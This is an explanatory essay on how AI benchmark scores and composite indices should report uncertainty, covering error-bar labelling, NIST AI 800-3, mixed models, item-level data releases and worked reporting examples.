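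Charts with error bars often leave the bars' meaning unclear. Ian Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* gives several examples. The data company Scale AI published unlabelled plus-or-minus figures. Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could describe a standard error or a confidence interval at any level. If Anthropic resampled only the repeated answers to each problem, the bars also omit the error from the choice of problems. Arawjo found 95% intervals used as error bars only in METR's time-horizon results.

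Epoch AI reports uncertainty in two ways. Its main benchmark chart shows one standard error on each side of the score, which its FAQ calls a confidence interval, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has 90% credible intervals. If the errors are normally distributed, the benchmark bars would have to be 1.64 times as long to match the index's 90% level.

### Why a standard-error bar misleads

An error bar that extends one standard error on each side of a score contains the true score only about 68% of the time, so on a chart of twenty models, about six true scores will lie outside their bars. But Arawjo argues that readers assume the true score is almost certainly inside the bar.

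Suppose two models took separate tests and scored 70 and 74, each with a standard error of 2 points. The difference has a standard error of 2.8 points, so two equally good models would differ by 4 points or more 16% of the time. Standard-error bars make the second model look clearly better, because they run from 68 to 72 and from 72 to 76 and only just touch. The 95% intervals, from 66.1 to 73.9 and from 70.1 to 77.9, overlap visibly.

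Comparing 95% intervals can mislead in the other direction, by hiding a significant difference. When two of them just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. The intervals are even more misleading if both models answered the same questions. If the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.6, the difference in the example has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 4-point lead is significant even though the 95% intervals overlap by almost 4 points.

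No single length of error bar around individual scores works for every comparison between models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the paper behind the statistics package evalstats, recommends publishing intervals for the differences between models. Miller suggests a table that lists, for each pair of models, the difference in score, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' results.

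In tables of single scores, Miller puts the standard error in parentheses below each score. Arawjo prefers 95% intervals in charts. These choices are compatible, because standard errors in a table are easy to combine, while people judge a chart by eye. Arawjo also proposes bars that fade out between the 95% and 99.9% intervals, because a hard edge encourages readers to treat values just inside and just outside it as completely different.

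The label on any error bar or interval should state what varied. The checklist in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) also covers whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. With 16 runs, the standard deviation between runs is four times the standard error of their average, so readers of an unlabelled bar could misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of four.

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) labels its intervals well. It gives approximate 95% intervals across five simulated communities and describes them as "conditional on the corpus, model and protocol", so readers know that another model might give a result well outside the interval. The paper also multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96 because it has only five observations.

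### The guidance in NIST AI 800-3

NIST published its guidance on analysing benchmark results, NIST AI 800-3, as a final report in February 2026. The guidance is technical and not legally binding. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to first choose between benchmark accuracy (on the exact questions in the benchmark) and generalized accuracy (on all questions of the same kind).

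The choice between reporting benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy changes the error bar, even for the same data. Suppose a model answers 200 questions five times each and gets 80% of the answers right, with half the variance coming from run-to-run noise. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.08/1000}$, or 0.9 points, for benchmark accuracy, and $\sqrt{0.08/200 + 0.08/1000}$, or 2.2 points, for generalized accuracy. If a publisher prints "80% ± 0.9" without naming the quantity, the error bar is correct for benchmark accuracy, but most readers want to know generalized accuracy.

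To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model. A simple model of this type for the chance $P_{mi}$ that AI model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$\log\frac{P_{mi}}{1-P_{mi}} = \theta_m + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the AI model's ability and $u_i$ is how easy the question is. "Mixed" refers to combining fixed quantities, such as the abilities, with random ones, such as the easiness of questions drawn from a larger population. Generalized accuracy is the average of $P_{mi}$ over that population. If $\theta_m$ is 1.5 and $\sigma$ is 2, the AI model has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, but its generalized accuracy is 71.5%, because its chance of answering correctly falls more on hard questions than it rises on easy ones.

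On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar estimates to a plain average but narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example about how question difficulty is distributed. According to NIST, evaluators can partly check these assumptions, and the checks may expose problems in the benchmark. The difficulty ratings assigned by GPQA-Diamond's question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 language models. Either different questions are hard for people and language models, or the writers' ratings are inaccurate.

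The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about whether arguments are valid. Compared with the argument task, their results on the table task were more consistent when the same question was repeated but varied more between questions. Extra questions could therefore help more on the table task, and extra runs on the argument task.

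NIST asks evaluators to define the accuracy they are estimating, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, but it prescribes no single formula. For generalized accuracy, the most questionable assumption is usually that the questions resemble a random sample from the population the claim is about. A mixed model can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions, and Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks had any randomly chosen items.

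In January 2026, NIST released a draft of a companion document on running and reporting evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope. In July, *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to this first draft.

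Composite scores have received less attention. NIST piloted its own composite score, CoRIx, in an evaluation called ARIA 0.1, but left the weighting of indicators and the propagation of measurement uncertainty to future work.

### What the publisher of a composite should release

A composite score has all the uncertainties of its component scores and some of its own, so its publisher has more to disclose than the publisher of a single benchmark.

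| Information to release | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The claim the score supports | It determines which sources of variation count as error. |
| Numbers of items, groups of related items, runs and raters | A thousand questions from ten templates may be less informative than a hundred unrelated ones. |
| Type and level of every interval | A 68% bar and a 95% bar can differ in length by a factor of two. |
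| Sources of error included and left out | An interval that covers only the items can miss a much larger error from the judge. |
| Weights, rescaling rules, treatment of missing results, and version | A new version can move a score by more than its sampling error, even if the model is unchanged. |
| Results for each item, run and rater | Readers can calculate paired differences, reliability and scores under other weights. |
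| Joint uncertainty across models | Separate intervals don't show which errors the models share. |

The first row is best settled before testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten national and EU-level members, advises evaluators to define the capability in advance, because the definition limits which conclusions the results can support. If evaluators adjust prompts or scoring rules during testing, the network asks them to document each change and its effect. This record also matters for uncertainty, because some of a prompt's score may be due to luck if it was chosen as the best of ten.

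Item-level results are the most useful entry in the table because readers can calculate many other statistics from them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the items, test conditions, responses and each response's score whenever this is legal and ethical. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models in one format, so the format works at a large scale.

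Publishing the questions could let them leak into training data, but many statistical checks don't need the text. Paired comparisons and clustered standard errors need only a table of right and wrong answers, with one code for each question and another for the passage or template it came from. Readers would still need the questions to confirm an error in the answer key. Epoch AI publishes its evaluation logs but blocks bots from reading them, and for FrontierMath it shows the models' work only on ten public questions.

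An index based on expert grades could publish each grade under a label such as "reviewer 3". Readers could then estimate the grades' reliability and how much reviewers differ in strictness. But with only three to five reviewers per domain, someone who knows the experts' views might guess which reviewer is which, so the publisher may have to release variance components or the agreement between reviewers instead.

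### Shared errors and joint uncertainty

Separate intervals for two models can't show whether their errors are correlated. Suppose an index calculates five plausible sets of scores, each under different assumptions about the benchmarks. Across the sets, model A scores 165, 167, 168, 170 and 172, and model B scores 163, 166, 166, 169 and 170. The ranges overlap heavily, but A leads in every set, which readers can't tell if the index publishes only the ranges.

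Averaging scores across models doesn't remove errors the models share. If one judge graded all the models, a claim that "frontier models now average 80%" needs a wider interval than one calculated as if the models' errors were independent. A claim that one model beats another may need a narrower one, because shared errors tend to cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

For a Bayesian index such as the ECI, the publisher can release the posterior draws, each containing a score for every model. A reader can then calculate the share of draws in which model A outscores model B, or find a model's rank in each draw. For a simple average, item-level results allow the same comparisons, since a reader can resample the questions and recalculate every model's score each time. A table of correlations between errors is more compact but less suitable for ranks and skewed distributions.

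Joint draws reflect only the uncertainty included in the statistical model that produced them. If a judge favours one developer and the model has no term for this, the favouritism raises that developer's scores in every draw.

### What a researcher who uses the score should report

A researcher who puts the score into a regression should report its reliability among the models in that regression. A publisher's reliability figure for all models can be far too high for a study of only the best ones, as with the test whose reliability fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The researcher should also report both the uncorrected and corrected estimates, with intervals, because the corrected one depends on assumptions about the error that some readers may reject.

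The most important of these assumptions is usually that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome. Researchers should list anything the score and outcome share, such as benchmarks, judges, prompts or source documents. They can also calculate how much shared errors could change the corrected slope. Two errors can't have a covariance larger than the product of their standard deviations, so if these are 0.5 and 0.4, the covariance is at most 0.2. With a true-score variance of 1, shared errors could change the corrected slope by at most 0.2.

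Reporting results under other weights and indices shows how much a score depends on the researcher's choices. These choices can change the conclusions when language models supply the data. Messing cites a study by Baumann and colleagues in which 31% of hypotheses tested with labels from leading language models produced wrong conclusions when the model or prompt varied. A dishonest researcher could reverse the sign of 68% of significant effects by deliberately choosing the configuration. Messing recommends reporting how results vary with fixed choices, such as the judge model, next to the main estimate. Naming the main index before seeing the results also helps, because readers then know it wasn't picked for being the most flattering.

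### Two claims rewritten

All the numbers in this example are invented. The bare leaderboard claim is: "Model B is the best at science, with 73 points against 70 for Model A." A full version could read:

> Model B scored 73.0 and Model A 70.0 on version 2.1 of the Science Index, an equally weighted average of four benchmarks with 250 unrelated questions each. The 95% intervals for generalized accuracy are 70.7 to 75.3 for B and 67.7 to 72.3 for A. Compared on the same questions, B led by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.0 to 5.0). Both models answered every question three times with one prompt template, and their answers were marked against answer keys. The intervals account for the choice of questions and run-to-run noise, but not for the template, the software or training on leaked questions. B led by 5.0 points (2.1 to 7.9) on the two public benchmarks and by 1.0 point (−1.9 to 3.9) on the two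 private ones. With any one benchmark left out, B's lead is between 2.0 and 4.3 points. The 1,000 item-level results for each run accompany this report.

The full version supports a lead on questions like these, which the overlapping intervals for the two scores would have hidden. It also shows that most of the lead comes from the public benchmarks, which is a reason for caution. The lead is 4.0 points larger on public questions than on private ones, with a 95% margin of 4.1 points, so leaked questions are a possible explanation but not an established one.

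The numbers in the regression example are also invented. The bare claim is: "More capable models are safer (slope 0.80, p < 0.001)." A full version could read:

Across 40 models from eight developers, safety scores were 0.80 points higher for each extra point of capability (95% interval 0.56 to 1.04, allowing for related models). The capability test's split-half reliability among these models was 0.80. Correcting for measurement error in the capability score raises the slope to 1.00 (0.67 to 1.33, including uncertainty in the reliability). The correction assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated, but one AI judge graded part of both tests. The corrected slope would be 0.90 if the errors correlated at 0.5, and 0.80 if they correlated perfectly. A second capability index, rescaled to the same units, gives a corrected slope of 0.70 (0.30 to 1.10). Leaving out one developer at a time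 gives slopes from 0.85 to 1.10. The researchers chose the first index before seeing any results. The analysis does not adjust for release date or show that making a model more capable makes it safer.

Here the positive relationship survives every check, but its size remains uncertain.

### The cost of full reporting

Some developers leave out error bars because repeating experiments takes too much computing power. *UGG* (2026), a paper on a geometry model with five billion parameters, reports none for this reason, since it would have required repeating the full training. This is a good reason not to estimate how results vary between training runs, but an evaluator can still calculate the error from the choice of test examples. That takes only one trained model and almost no extra computing, and the evaluator can label the interval as conditional on that training run.

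Extra runs at test time take less compute than retraining, and the first few help most. In an example by Miller where the model's chances of success on the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third. Four runs cut it by half, and unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

An evaluator can also reduce error by spending the same budget differently. On AILuminate, Messing projected that using fewer items and more judges would lower the standard error by 9% at no extra cost. On MMLU, varying the prompt once the items had run out roughly halved the error at larger budgets, compared with spending only on items. A small pilot can show how to divide the budget. In a separate test by Messing, a pilot led to the same broad advice as a full study eight times as large.

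The objection is stronger for human ratings and long agent tasks, where each extra observation may cost a lot. The international network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. An evaluator who can afford only one judge could still disclose that the interval omits judge error and quote an estimate of that error from a similar benchmark. The estimate may not transfer well, but it is almost certainly better than assuming zero error.

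### False precision

A more fundamental objection is that intervals make a bad measurement look scientific. If leaked questions raise a model's score on a 2,000-question test from a deserved 70% to 78%, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 80%, far above what the model deserved. An interval can also be narrow when the test measures the wrong thing, for example if a test of "reasoning" mostly measures reading comprehension. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to.

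Reporting 78% without an interval would leave the same bias and give readers even less idea of the random error. Arawjo suggests that slightly conservative intervals are reasonable because benchmarks have doubtful validity. But slightly wider intervals can't replace an estimate of the bias, which could be zero for one model and ten points for another.

Evaluators do better to measure such a bias separately by comparing scores on public and new questions, as in the leaderboard example, or to keep the whole test private. NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that uses datasets developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Private data greatly reduce the risk of leaks, but outsiders can't check the questions for errors or judge whether they suit the claim. The publisher of a private test therefore has to supply more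 evidence that the test is valid, such as sample questions and an independent audit of the answer keys.
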